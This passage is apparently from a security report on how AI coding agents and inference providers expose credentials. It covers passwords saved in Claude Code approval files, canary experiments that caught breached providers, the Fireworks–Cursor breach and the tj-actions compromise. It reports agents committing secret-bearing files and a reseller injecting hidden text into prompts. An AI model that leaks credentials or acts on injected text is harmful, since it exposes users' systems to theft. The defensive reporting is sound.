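| `~/.claude/settings.json` | One user's settings for all projects | Someone puts it in an environment variable |
| `~/.claude.json` | Login session, MCP server configurations, caches | The program stores it there to log in or connect |

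Anthropic's *Settings reference* lists which settings each file can hold. Anthropic explains that installing Claude Code does not create any settings files, and that the program writes `settings.local.json` the first time a user gives a standing approval for a command. The 30-day limit on transcripts does not apply to settings, which have to last to be useful.

The file `~/.claude.json` has to contain credentials to serve its purpose. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also keeps the five most recent dated backups of its configuration files. A key that a developer removes from an MCP server's configuration may therefore remain in older backups until newer ones replace them.

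Other coding agents keep similar records. OpenAI's Codex stores its sessions under `~/.codex/sessions/`, also as text with one record per line. *Every AI coding agent writes the secrets you paste*, a post by Ishannaik, describes a program that searches the histories of about 30 coding agents for secrets. Ishannaik writes that agents re-read these logs as context, so a secret "keeps resurfacing". This is true of a resumed session, but a new Claude Code session brings back only what the agent saved in its notes.

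Debugging files can hold a credential that never appeared in the conversation. Each request to a model provider includes a header, which the model does not see, containing the key or token that identifies the customer. If a harness saves a full copy of a failed request without removing this header, the file contains a working credential for the provider's service.

The security company Radware found keys in instruction files in public repositories. Developers write these files to tell their agents about a project's conventions. Examples are CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, GEMINI.md for Google's Gemini CLI and AGENTS.md for Codex. Radware's *The New .env* describes a note that its researchers saw repeatedly, on how to fix an "API key invalid" error. People may write such notes because they help an agent that keeps hitting the error. But the agent reads the file at the start of every session, so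 a key in it enters the context whether or not the task needs it, and a developer who shares the project's code shares the key too.

### Passwords in approved commands

The largest survey of these by-products concerns the permission rules that Claude Code saves. Claude Code asks for permission before it runs most commands. If the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves a rule in `.claude/settings.local.json` that lets it run matching commands without asking.

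Sometimes the rule is a pattern, such as any command that begins with `npm test`. At other times it is the exact command. Suppose an agent needs to look something up in a company's database and proposes this:

`PGPASSWORD=example-password psql -h db.example.com`

The first part of the command gives the database program its password. If Claude Code offers the exact command as the rule and the user accepts, the password goes into the settings file as plain text. The rule has to match the command character by character, so the simplest approach is to store the whole command.

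To help prevent the file from being published, Claude Code adds it to the user's global git ignore list when it first writes the file inside a git repository (git is the program that most developers use to record and share versions of their code). The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) explains why this often fails. The global list applies to only one user on one computer. Claude Code does not add the file to the project's own ignore list, which is shared with the code, so a colleague who copies the project is not protected. Git also keeps tracking any file that someone committed before the entry existed.

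People who know the risks make this mistake too. A developer who works in security writes on ironPeak's site that they approved commands after glancing at them for half a second, then found the settings file, containing database passwords and API keys, in their own git history.

The first count came from packages on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript code. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* credits Kirill Efimov with first noticing the settings file inside published packages. Lakera, a security company, then scanned about 46,500 packages. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 428 packages contained the file and 33 of the files, in 30 packages, held credentials. Claude Code's precaution does not keep the file out of npm packages, because npm builds a package from the project folder and does not read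 the user's global git settings.

In November 2026 the security company Apiiro published a much larger survey, of public GitHub repositories. Apiiro found 104,185 copies of the settings file, and 1,122 of them (about 1.1%) contained at least one secret. Lakera's rate was 7.7%, and although it had only 428 files, the difference is too large to be due to chance. The companies searched different places and may have defined credentials differently.

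File length is another possible reason. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Apiiro found a secret in one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes, but in fewer than one in 500 files smaller than 500 bytes. Each standing approval adds a line to the file, and nothing removes it when the task ends. If package publishers tend to have used Claude Code longer on those projects, their files would be longer and more likely to contain a secret.

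Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with two recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The behaviour depends on how the harness stores approvals, so a better model would not fix it. Apiiro also compared 16 coding agents and found that only Claude Code writes the full approved command into a project file by default. The comparison covered only files inside the project. An agent that keeps its approvals in the user's home folder could still store a password there, although the user would be less likely to publish it.

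### Reconciling Apiiro's totals

Press reports of Apiiro's survey gave several different totals. The headline number is 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports 1,122 secrets in the settings files and 1,160 elsewhere, which adds up to only 2,282. The totals differ because 1,122 is the number of files, which contained 1,379 distinct secrets. Adding the 1,160 found elsewhere gives 2,539.

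IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026), a detailed account in Japanese, gives most of the breakdown by location. The third row below is the total minus the first two rows.

| Location | Secrets | Where Apiiro found them |
|---|---|---|
| Current copies of `settings.local.json` | 1,379 | 1,122 files |
| Older versions of the same file, in git history | 734 | 509 repositories |
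| Shared `settings.json` files, agent transcripts and similar files | 426 | 298 shared settings files, plus the others |
| Total | 2,539 | 1,994 repositories |

The second row contains secrets that no longer appear in any current copy, usually because someone had deleted the file. Git keeps every committed version, so anyone who downloads the repository can still recover the secrets. The same secrets also appeared in 211 forks of 74 repositories.

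The files had also been public for a long time. When Apiiro searched in early November, the median time since someone first committed the file was 217 days, and in 118 repositories it was more than a year. A password that was in the file from the start and still works has been exposed for all of that time. Apiiro therefore advises developers to replace every credential the file has ever held before cleaning up the repository.

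Of the 1,379 secrets in current files, 379 were database passwords. Another 122 were service keys for Supabase, a company that hosts databases, and 23 were keys to Amazon's cloud. Apiiro traced the files to 63 organisations. The most powerful credentials included a database company's administrator key and the owner password for a database of medical records.

### Anthropic's reply

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on 7 November on the discussion forum Hacker News. IT Post reports that he acknowledged that Claude Code had not removed secrets from saved commands, and said the team was considering options including a basic scan for secrets and having auto mode catch the problem. He recommended using auto mode instead of permission rules and turning on GitHub's secret scanning. His reply did not include a fix or a date for one.

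Cherny also argued that Claude Code already tells git to ignore the file, and that the public copies exist because people created or committed them by hand. Apiiro's data make this doubtful as a general explanation. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories Apiiro traced, a commit that changed the file listed Claude as a co-author, and the company concludes that Claude often commits the file itself.

The co-author line shows that Claude helped make the commit, but not who was responsible. A person may have told Claude to commit everything in the folder, and the commit that changed the file may not be the one that added the password. A user who leaves commits to the agent may never see which files go into them. Because the harness wrote the password into the file, it is well placed to keep that file out of a commit.

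### How the surveys decide what is a secret

A program that searches for secrets must infer from the text alone whether a string is a secret. Some keys are easy to recognize because they have a fixed length and begin with characters that identify the service. Passwords are harder to recognize because they can be any word.

Apiiro counted a value as a secret if it matched a known key format, or if it was a password or token next to the address of a public server. Each one also had to be confirmed by an AI review. Of the 1,379 secrets, 636 qualified by their format and 743 by the address beside them. The second rule leaves out passwords for test databases on a developer's own computer, which would inflate the count, but probably also real passwords for servers inside company networks.

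Apiiro ran two popular scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, on the 1,122 files. Gitleaks detected a secret in 564 files and TruffleHog in 643, while both missed 215. These figures imply that the two scanners flagged only 300 files in common. Apiiro explains that a password in the middle of a command looks like any other word. A scanner built around key formats may not have a rule for the text after `PGPASSWORD=`, even though a person can tell that it is a password.

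A count therefore depends heavily on the detector. With gitleaks alone, Apiiro would have reported about half as many affected files. Its broader rules catch more real passwords, but they can also flag more false ones, such as a made-up password in an example command, and the AI reviewer may not remove them all. IT Post points out that Apiiro sells security products. Lakera and Radware do too, so all three have a commercial reason to look for large numbers, although Apiiro did publish the rules behind its count.

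The surveys also count different things, so their figures can't be added into a meaningful total. Chen and colleagues count issues, and an affected skill typically has two. Apiiro counts distinct secrets, and Lakera counts files and packages.

These numbers are all small compared with those for ordinary code. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) cites GitGuardian, a company that sells secret detection, which counted nearly 29 million secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. It found that code written with AI tools leaked secrets at about twice the rate of code written by human developers alone. These figures cover everything people commit to repositories, including keys in source code, so they do not measure what agents leave in transcripts and settings. Public repositories are also a poor guide to the transcripts and home-folder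 files on private computers, most of which are never published.

### Whether the secrets worked, and whether anyone used them

Apiiro did not try any of the credentials it found or connect to any of the servers. Trying one would have meant logging in to a stranger's database, which may be illegal even for a researcher with good intentions. The company notified some of the owners, and one organisation confirmed that its key had been live, The Hacker News reports. This single confirmation is almost no help in estimating what share of the 1,379 credentials worked, because most owners may not have received a notice or answered it.

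Some of the keys have probably stopped working. GitHub scans public repositories and reports keys in recognised formats to the services that issued them, some of which cancel the keys automatically. It can't do this for plain passwords, because nothing in their text identifies the issuer. So the 743 secrets that Apiiro identified by the address beside them may be more likely to work than the 636 with a recognisable format, even though a recognisable format is stronger evidence that a string is a secret.

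The surveys contain even less evidence about theft. Apiiro does not report whether anyone had used the secrets, and it could not have found out by searching public files. Anyone can download a public repository, and the owner of a password in it does not learn who has read the file. A theft would show up, if at all, in the login records of the service the credential opens, and someone would have to check them. Researchers can test for theft by planting canary credentials, which are fake and have no legitimate user, so any attempt to use one shows that somebody has read it.

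## An experiment with fake credentials planted in prompts

Between July and November 2026, a team at the security company Dragos, led by its chief research officer, HD Moore, sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing canary credentials. Moore published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks*. Intruders had been copying prompts at three or more companies that run AI models, and none of those companies knew until Dragos told them. The team also found that sellers were reading prompts through ordinary logging, and that one AI lab's systems had opened private links from prompts the lab was not supposed to keep.

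### The companies between a user and a model

In the GitHub example, the developer's harness sent requests directly to the company that made the model. Many requests take a longer path, through inference providers, routers or resellers. An inference provider is a company that runs models, often ones made by others, and charges for their use. A router, such as OpenRouter, gives customers one account and forwards each request to one of many inference providers. A reseller sells access to a model that someone else may be running, and on some open marketplaces the seller with the lowest price gets the request.

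McDaniel (2026) explains in *Dragos Canary Study* that a request can pass through several routers before it reaches a model, and that every company on the way can see the whole prompt and response. Encrypting the connections does not prevent this, because each company decrypts the request before forwarding it.

Customers usually can't see the chain, so Dragos devised two ways to trace it. Each request contained the address of an image on a Dragos server, and any system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time of the fetch. The team also sent slightly malformed requests. When a company at the far end rejects one, each router on the way back wraps the error message in its own, and the layers reveal the chain. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026), Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included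 a system it could not identify.

### What a planted secret can reveal

The bait included web links, host names, passwords and keys to the cloud platform Amazon Web Services (AWS). The AWS keys worked, but they gave access to empty accounts in which Dragos logged all activity.

Each secret appeared in exactly one request, so a login with it would identify a single prompt. Dragos had recorded which model, router and privacy setting it used for each prompt. A login with a key shared by all the prompts would have shown only that someone had leaked it.

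That identifies the route, but a route can include several companies, and comparing routes helps narrow down which one leaked the secrets. If secrets leak when sent to provider X through either router A or router B, but not when sent to provider Y through router A, then provider X is the likely source. A leak at Dragos itself is unlikely, because it would have exposed secrets no matter where the team had sent them.

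The method can't detect someone who reads the fake credentials but doesn't use them, such as an intruder who saves prompts for later or wants trade secrets rather than keys. A provider with no alarms may therefore still be leaking, and three breaches is a minimum. Dividing three by 2,000 also doesn't give a breach rate, because many routes can lead to the same provider.

A canary also doesn't identify who read it. Dragos sees a network address, a time and sometimes the name of the software, which may not be enough to tell an employee from an intruder or an automated program. Some kinds of bait are more informative than others. A malware scanner might open a web link for legitimate reasons. A security tool might test an AWS key once to see whether it is live, but it would have no reason to create new user accounts with the key.

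### Intruders at three providers

The largest breach involved a couple of hundred AWS keys. Dragos had sent each key in only one request, all to the same provider, during a few short periods in late October, and the attacker obtained every request from those periods. Some of the keys were in requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. KBY Technologies reports that Dragos infers the attacker was copying requests as they entered the provider's systems. Nobody has confirmed this, but it would mean the attacker had a copy before any storage rule could apply.

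The attacker tested some of the keys within hours, so only a very short-lived token would have expired in time. The attacker then listed the accounts' storage folders, searched the AWS services where companies keep secrets, and tried to add user accounts, which could have preserved access after the owner cancelled the stolen key. The attacker also tried to switch on the AI models that Amazon offers through its Bedrock service. The stolen keys were used in tens of thousands of calls to AWS, roughly a hundred or more per key. Because the accounts were empty, the experiment does not show how much damage the attacker could have done with a real company's key.

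The earliest of the three breaches dates from mid-July. In the two smaller ones, the stolen requests included some that Dragos had marked for zero data retention. Someone used secrets from two of the providers together, almost immediately, from a single rented server, so one attacker had apparently broken into both. On 1 November this attacker began using ARTEX, an AI-driven tool for finding and exploiting weaknesses, but only to confirm that stolen keys still worked.

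The providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that Dragos considers it almost certain the attackers copied those too. The inference is strongest for the largest breach, because an attacker who took every one of Dragos's requests was probably taking everything.

### Sellers who turned on logging

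Sellers on the marketplace offered models at the lowest price, turned on request logging and collected the prompts that customers sent them, so the leaks did not require a break-in. Some sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One person in France, using a Mac, took passwords from two prompts and typed them in by hand to try to log in to Dragos's test servers as an administrator.

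A customer's prompts could reach such a seller even if the customer never chose the marketplace. Dragos found a router that forwarded some of its traffic there without disclosing it, though the router's operator later told Dragos that this had stopped. McDaniel adds that one seller inserted about 1,000 hidden text tokens into every prompt. Resellers can therefore change prompts as well as read them, which is a particular risk for agents because they may act on the added text.

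Cornelißen's *Dragos* (2026) reports that, according to Dragos, some of the cheap capacity on these marketplaces runs on stolen keys. A thief who can run models at someone else's expense can sell the access, which could explain why the attacker in the largest breach tried to switch on Bedrock's models.

### Links opened from prompts

The third problem was that a Chinese AI lab's systems fetched the secret links from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models between July and October. Among prompts marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, the share was about two-thirds, so the markings do not seem to have made any difference. The lab's systems also fetched links from prompts that Dragos sent to US companies that resold its models.

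Moore's post did not name the lab, but OpenRouter emailed its users a warning that third parties might have read prompts sent to models from MiniMax, a Chinese company. Test links in those prompts were opened 40 to 130 hours later, according to 송 (2026) in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*. On 26 November, Reuters reported that Dragos had identified the lab as MiniMax (Le Monde Informatique, *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données*, 2026).

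A system that opens a link days after answering the request must have kept at least the link. Opening a link is not theft, though, and the program that does it may be harmless.

In one case, people as well as programs had access to a link. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt, someone posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a workplace app from the Chinese company ByteDance. Within two minutes, six devices in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so the person who posted it must have had access to a stored copy. KBY Technologies concludes that this was a copy of the full prompt, but a list of links would have been enough. The people in the chat may have been investigating Dragos's complaint. Someone could have searched a log for the eight characters and shown the result to colleagues, but the link had still been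 stored for 24 days.

The routine fetching stopped on 22 October. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) reports that the researchers later saw attempts to download private code repositories mentioned in their MiniMax prompts. They also saw unusual traffic from the Moscow region connected with the links, but could not confirm that anyone there had opened them.

Cornelißen reports that a large US provider, like the Chinese companies, returned to an old link. It fetched the secret link more than two months after a single request to its search service. It is not obvious why a search service would open a link so long after the request, though it has good reason to open links in general.

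### What a zero-data-retention flag controls

Zero data retention is only a promise, and requesting it does not technically prevent storage. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that OpenRouter's setting restricts a request to endpoints with zero-data-retention status, where an endpoint is a provider's entry point for a particular model. The setting therefore affects which companies receive the request, but not what they do with it. A separate setting, off by default, excludes providers that may store data. If customers only opt out of training, providers that keep data for other purposes can still store their prompts.

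The promise may also bind only the first company that receives the request. If that company forwards the request, the next one may not receive the flag and may have made no such promise to the customer. If nobody told the customer that the second company was involved, the customer has no contract with it.

Keeping the promise would have prevented some of the failures that Dragos found, but not all of them.

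| Failure | Would deleting each request after answering it have prevented the leak? |
|---|---|
| An intruder copies requests as they arrive | No, because the intruder already has a copy |
| A reseller logs requests and reads them | Only if the reseller had not already read or copied them, which the customer cannot check |
| A lab's systems open links days later | Yes, if deletion had covered the security logs as well |

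### How the companies responded

On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers, withdrawn zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints and notified all potentially affected customers. OpenRouter said the findings did not show a breach of its own systems. It included some of the 125 endpoints as a precaution, so the figure is not a count of leaks. The company is adapting Dragos's method to test providers continuously and is checking network paths for forwarding to third parties. Endpoints that lost their status must pass validation to regain it.

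Three inference providers had published notices by then. Cornelißen summarises what they disclosed:

| Provider | What happened | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent put an access token in a public code repository. The token opened a private collection of prompt samples, which someone downloaded and searched for credentials. | Requests to three models, mainly on four days between 24 June and 14 July |
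| Phala | An attacker took over a server that was running without its full security protections, and could read requests during processing. | Requests to one DeepSeek model through OpenRouter, 21 October to 8 November |
| Novita | A routing error sent some requests to MiniMax's own service, where third parties may have read or stored them. | Some requests to MiniMax models; no dates given |

Together AI's *Security event* (2026) describes the leak most relevant to agents, in which an agent exposed a credential that then exposed other people's prompts. Together had collected these prompt samples for software testing, and they included five decoy credentials from security researchers, according to Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*. The date of the last samples fits the earliest of Dragos's three breaches, but Dragos has not named the providers,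 so the match is only a guess. Together has since made zero data retention the default for new accounts and tightened its rules for coding agents.

MiniMax published its explanation on 24 November. It said that a security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax acknowledged that the affected requests included ones that OpenRouter's report identified as zero data retention. It has deleted the recorded links and turned the system off on the forwarding paths it has confirmed. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that prompts or responses had reached third parties, apart from the opened links.

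This explanation fits the routine fetching, which was automatic and did not depend on the router. A log of links could also have supplied the link in the Feishu chat. But The News International reports that MiniMax did not comment on the chat or on the attempts to download code. A scanner that checks links for threats would not explain the chat or the download attempts.

Atlas Cloud, a US company that resells MiniMax's models, stopped sending traffic to MiniMax. It told customers who had used three of the models to treat any secret in their requests as exposed and to revoke it.

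### Dragos's interests and the missing names

Dragos and McDaniel's employer, GitGuardian, both benefit when customers worry about leaked secrets. Dragos sells security monitoring, including a product for software supply chains, and Moore tells readers in the post's subtitle that their "AI supply chain needs canaries". GitGuardian used the study to promote its secret-detection tool.

Other companies have nevertheless confirmed important parts of the study, although doing so did them some harm. Together disclosed a theft of prompts that included decoys, MiniMax acknowledged opening links from flagged requests, and OpenRouter removed suppliers. Dragos's account is still the main evidence for the findings about resellers and unidentified systems, and for the number of breached providers.

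That account is harder to check because, as of 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the three providers it removed, and neither company has said whether they are the three that Dragos found to be breached. OpenRouter says it notified affected users even where a provider had not published a notice. But anyone who used one of those providers directly depends on the provider to tell them that their credentials may need replacing.

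Developers can run a small version of the test themselves. Dragos advises them to put canary credentials in their own requests and treat any use of one as an incident. Each canary should go to only one provider, or its use will not show where the leak was.

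## Incidents in which stored or in-memory credentials were stolen

The keys that Dragos planted led only to empty accounts, but in other reported incidents attackers stole real credentials. In autumn 2026 an attacker found working credentials in the stored agent traces of Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, and ended up distributing malware through Cursor's marketplace. In March 2025 attackers read secrets from the memory of machines that build software and printed them in logs, some of which were public.

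A well-documented incident proves that a particular way of exploiting a leftover copy of a credential works outside the laboratory, but not how often attackers use it. Companies can't report thefts they never notice, and nobody knows how many other trace archives contain live credentials that no one has stolen.

### The breaches at Fireworks AI

The Cursor incident began at Fireworks AI, an inference provider with more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) summarises the company's two bulletins. In the first, Fireworks reported that the intruder had reached environment variables used in evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts, and that these variables included API keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. Fireworks had no evidence at that point that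 anyone had touched customers' datasets.

By 9 November, an investigation with the security company Palo Alto Networks had found that the intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and unfinished model weights.

Another breach followed a security incident on 23 October at a cloud company that hosted Fireworks's research machines. A day later, an intruder used that company to reach Fireworks's development machines and ran an unauthorised workload, which exposed more customer data, according to Greig (2026) in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said tens of thousands of files were stolen, some of them containing customer data.

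Fireworks connects the early October breach with a criminal group that steals access to language models and resells it, a practice known as LLMjacking. Greig reports that Google's incident responders have seen such thefts lead to more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day. It is less clear whether the same group carried out the later breach. Fireworks's bulletin refers to "the unauthorized third party", as if there were only one, but Claims Journal notes that the company did not say who was responsible. By mid-November, the company also had not explained how its internal credentials first leaked.

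*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks found no evidence that anyone had read prompts or responses passing through its inference service, which retains no data by default. That default did not protect the traces Cursor lost, because Cursor had shared them with Fireworks separately, through a cloud storage bucket, rather than in inference requests.

### From agent traces to Cursor's internal services

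Cursor described the rest of the attack on 13 November in Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*. The bucket held traces of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, that Cursor had permission to use for training models. It held no sessions from users in Privacy Mode, a setting that keeps their prompts and code out of this data. The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and that Fireworks had exposed, and used it to copy data from the bucket.
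2. A small number of the traces contained credentials that nobody had redacted.
3. Starting with those credentials, the attacker got into some of the online software services that Cursor uses.
4. From these services the attacker took archived source code, customer-support emails, usage figures and summaries of some agent conversations. The attacker also took credentials that users had sent to Cursor's support team.
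5. On 29 October the attacker used another stolen credential to place altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the cache that serves Cursor's extension marketplace.

The bucket was read-only, so the attacker could not change the traces. But each credential in a trace has its own permissions, which the bucket's read-only setting does not limit. By step 5, the attacker was replacing software that other people were about to install.

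Cursor does not say whose credentials the attacker used to access its services. They probably came from its own employees, who presumably also use its coding agent, since a customer's key would not normally give access to Cursor's internal tools. Unless the credentials came from the few newer traces, they still worked at least nine months after an agent session recorded them. If they had expired within a few weeks, the attacker could not have used them to log in.

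The attacker obtained traces from fewer than 0.05% of users outside Privacy Mode, and API credentials belonging to less than 0.01% of customers. Cursor gives no absolute numbers. The percentages are a poor guide to the harm, since a few credentials were enough to get into the company's internal services. Cursor does not report that the attacker used any customer's API credentials against that customer's own accounts.

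The table separates what Cursor reported from what outsiders have to infer.

| Place | What the attacker could take | What the attacker did with it | What Cursor has not established or disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | Cursor's bucket key | Copied data from the bucket | When this happened, and which breach exposed the key |
| Trace bucket | Agent traces, a few with working credentials | Got into software services | Whose credentials they were |
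| Software services | Old code, support emails, more credentials | Used one credential to change the marketplace cache | Where that credential was stored |
| Marketplace cache | Control over some of the extension files sent to users | Distributed an altered extension | How many machines ran it |

The marketplace credential may well have been in an archived code repository, since developers often leave keys in code. Cursor has since added secret scanning to all its repositories, which fits this guess but does not confirm it.

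### The altered Claude Code extension

Cursor's editor is built on Microsoft's VS Code, and its users can add extensions from a marketplace that Cursor runs. The marketplace caches extensions from a public registry, Open VSX. The attacker changed the cache, so they did not have to break into Open VSX or Anthropic. The altered copies had the genuine extension's identifier, so they did not appear in the marketplace as a separate, suspicious product.

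The affected versions were available from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time on 29 October, roughly 11 hours. At most 5,000 users requested them in that time, though this figure refers to downloads, not infected machines.

Cursor's *Security notice*, published the same day, says the extension tried to add the attacker's key to the machine's list of keys allowed to log in through SSH, a standard program for remote logins. It then tried to turn on the SSH service and open a reverse tunnel, an outgoing connection from the victim's machine that the attacker can use to get back in. Background scripts retried the tunnel about once a minute, even if the user had uninstalled the extension.

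Turning on SSH requires administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most Windows and macOS machines, and its code also contained errors, so the attacker could not have logged in to those machines. The extension still added the attacker's key, installed the background scripts and sent details of the machine to the attacker's server. Researchers at Phorion and OpenSourceMalware separately analysed the extension and also found the added key and the attempted tunnel, according to Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*.

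The details the extension sent included the names of the user's environment variables, but not their values. An attacker who sees GITHUB_TOKEN in the list can infer that the machine probably has a GitHub token, but cannot read the token. The attacker may have wanted to know which machines were worth returning to, although Cursor does not give a motive. The notice does not list agent transcripts among the data collected, so the malware inventoried possible credentials without stealing them.

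If the tunnel had worked, someone logged in under the developer's account could have read the variables' values, along with the transcripts and settings files that agents keep in the home folder. Cursor therefore told owners of affected machines to replace every credential accessible from them, and to do so from a different, trusted machine.

### Cursor's remedies

Cursor deactivated the Fireworks key, cut off Fireworks's access to all shared datasets and moved its inference traffic elsewhere. It replaced the exposed credentials it had found, starting with the riskiest, and then every other credential in use across its internal systems. It emailed customers' administrators lists of the keys to replace and asked the services that had issued those keys to revoke them. It last saw activity from the attacker on 1 November and blocked that attempt.

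Cursor's account describes the discovery of the intrusion before the attack on the marketplace. If the events happened in that order, Cursor was already revoking credentials when the attacker used one it had not yet revoked. An attacker with many stolen files needs only one overlooked credential, which is a good reason to replace even those that show no sign of exposure.

Cursor has also restricted more of its credentials so that they work only from their intended location. If the bucket key had worked only from Fireworks's network, a copy on the attacker's own computer would have been useless. But this restriction would not have stopped an attacker running programs on Fireworks's machines, as someone was on 24 October.

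Deleting old traces would also have helped, and it would not have interrupted the product, because Cursor kept the exposed data for historical analysis. Redacting the credentials before sharing the traces would have stopped the attack at the same point, if it had caught them all.

### Notion and Uber

Two other companies have traced thefts to Fireworks. Notion, which makes note-taking and document software, used Fireworks to categorize conversations with its AI assistant. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that the exposed data included chat transcripts and came from fewer than 1% of its workspaces. For the vast majority of those workspaces, the transcripts had no author labels and omitted the results of tool calls.

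Leaving tool results out of transcripts keeps out credentials that tools return, such as the GitHub token that a diagnostic script printed, but not keys that users paste into the chat. Notion advised affected customers to replace any keys they had pasted. Removing the author's name does not protect a key either, because the format of many keys reveals which service they open. *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026) reported on 17 November that Notion had since said third-party API keys were exposed.

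Fireworks told Notion on 2 November about stolen data that turned out to be synthetic test data, but did not say that real customer data might be involved until 6 November. Notion contacted its customers on 9 November. If the attacker took the transcripts on 24 October, they could have had a customer's key for 16 days before its owner knew to revoke it.

A similar delay occurred at Uber, although the stolen data had nothing to do with agents. David reports that on 7 October someone used the vendor's valid credentials to read drivers' licence data from a cloud environment that Uber had set up for the vendor. Uber's alerts did not go off. Fireworks had discovered the misuse and begun to contain it the day before. Uber heard about it on 9 October and cut the connection.

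The Cursor, Notion and Uber cases may not be independent, because the three companies share a supplier and perhaps an attacker. David points out that no public statement confirms a single intrusion behind all three. Even if there were several intrusions, three customers of one company are weak evidence of how often inference providers in general lose their customers' credentials.

### Secrets taken from the memory of build machines

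The March 2025 attack stole credentials from a kind of machine that AI agents also use, though it did not involve an agent. Many software projects have GitHub run a series of steps, called a workflow, whenever someone changes the code. A workflow might test the program and then publish it. The machine that runs it, called a runner, often needs passwords, for example to upload the finished program. Developers build workflows partly from ready-made steps, called actions, that other people maintain.

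The action tj-actions/changed-files, which more than 23,000 repositories used, lists the files that a change affects. According to *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised* (Esler, 2025), an attacker added a malicious commit at 16:57 UTC on 14 March 2025, gave it a title that suggested routine maintenance, and pointed all 361 of the action's tags at it. A tag is a label such as "v45" that developers use to choose a version. Because the attacker had moved the tags, workflows that used them fetched the malicious code the next time they ran, even if their owners had changed nothing and had chosen an old version.

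According to OSV, the code downloaded a script that searched the memory of Runner Worker, the process that manages a job on the runner, and printed the secrets it found to the build log. Runner Worker holds the secrets for the whole job, so a compromised step that only needed to list changed files could take credentials, such as a cloud password, that the developer had meant for another step.

The script encoded the secrets twice in Base64, a standard encoding that uses letters, digits and a few symbols and that anyone can reverse in seconds. According to heise's *Attack via GitHub action tool spied out secrets*, this was meant to keep automatic filters from recognising the secrets and removing them from the log.

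*Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists cloud access keys, GitHub tokens, npm tokens and private RSA keys among the secrets at risk. Sharma (2025), whose company StepSecurity detected the compromise, warned that these secrets were appearing in public build logs. Anyone can usually read a public project's logs, whereas a private project's logs are visible only to people with access to the project.

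Only some of the 23,000 repositories that used the action lost secrets. A repository lost secrets only if its workflow ran while the malicious code was in place, on 14 or 15 March, and had secrets in memory for the code to print. The security company Wiz found dozens of public repositories with exposed secrets, according to Security Affairs' *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised in supply chain attack*. A later, second-hand account, *The tj-actions/changed-files Supply Chain Attack*, puts the number at 218, or about 1% of the repositories that used the action.

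That account calls the secrets in the 218 repositories "confirmed exfiltrated", which goes further than Wiz's evidence. In its early analysis, Wiz had not seen the script send any secrets to an attacker's server, but the attacker did not need one, because anyone could open the public logs and decode the secrets. The logs therefore prove that the secrets were exposed, and it is reasonable to infer that the attacker collected some of them. As with the public settings files, however, the logs do not prove that anyone used the secrets.

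Removing the malicious code did not remove the secrets from existing logs. The secrets would normally have disappeared with the runner's memory, but they were now stored with no obvious deletion date. heise advised developers to search their logs for doubly encoded text, delete the affected files and change the secrets.

Developers now run coding agents in the same workflows, often with a model provider's API key among the job's secrets. If an agent had shared a job with the compromised action, the script could have taken that key too. An agent that reads the build log to diagnose a failed build can also spread such a leak.

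The attack on tj-actions may have started with a stolen credential. CISA says that an earlier compromise of another action, reviewdog/action-setup, may have made it possible. *The tj-actions/changed-files Supply Chain Attack* traces the attack back further, to late November 2024, when an attacker obtained a token belonging to a maintainer of SpotBugs, a tool for finding programming errors. If that is right, the token was stolen more than three months before other people's secrets appeared in public logs.

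## Studies of what checkpoints save and what restoring them revives

The tj-actions attackers could read secrets from a build machine's memory only while a job was running. A checkpoint removes that time limit, because any credential in the saved state can stay in storage for months. Restoring an old checkpoint can also bring back a deleted credential or an approval the agent has already used.

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 systems that save and restore agents, and sorts them by what a restore brings back. Framework checkpoints contain the conversation and the agent's progress through its task. Workspace checkpoints contain project files. Sandbox snapshots contain a whole virtual machine, including the memory of its running programs.

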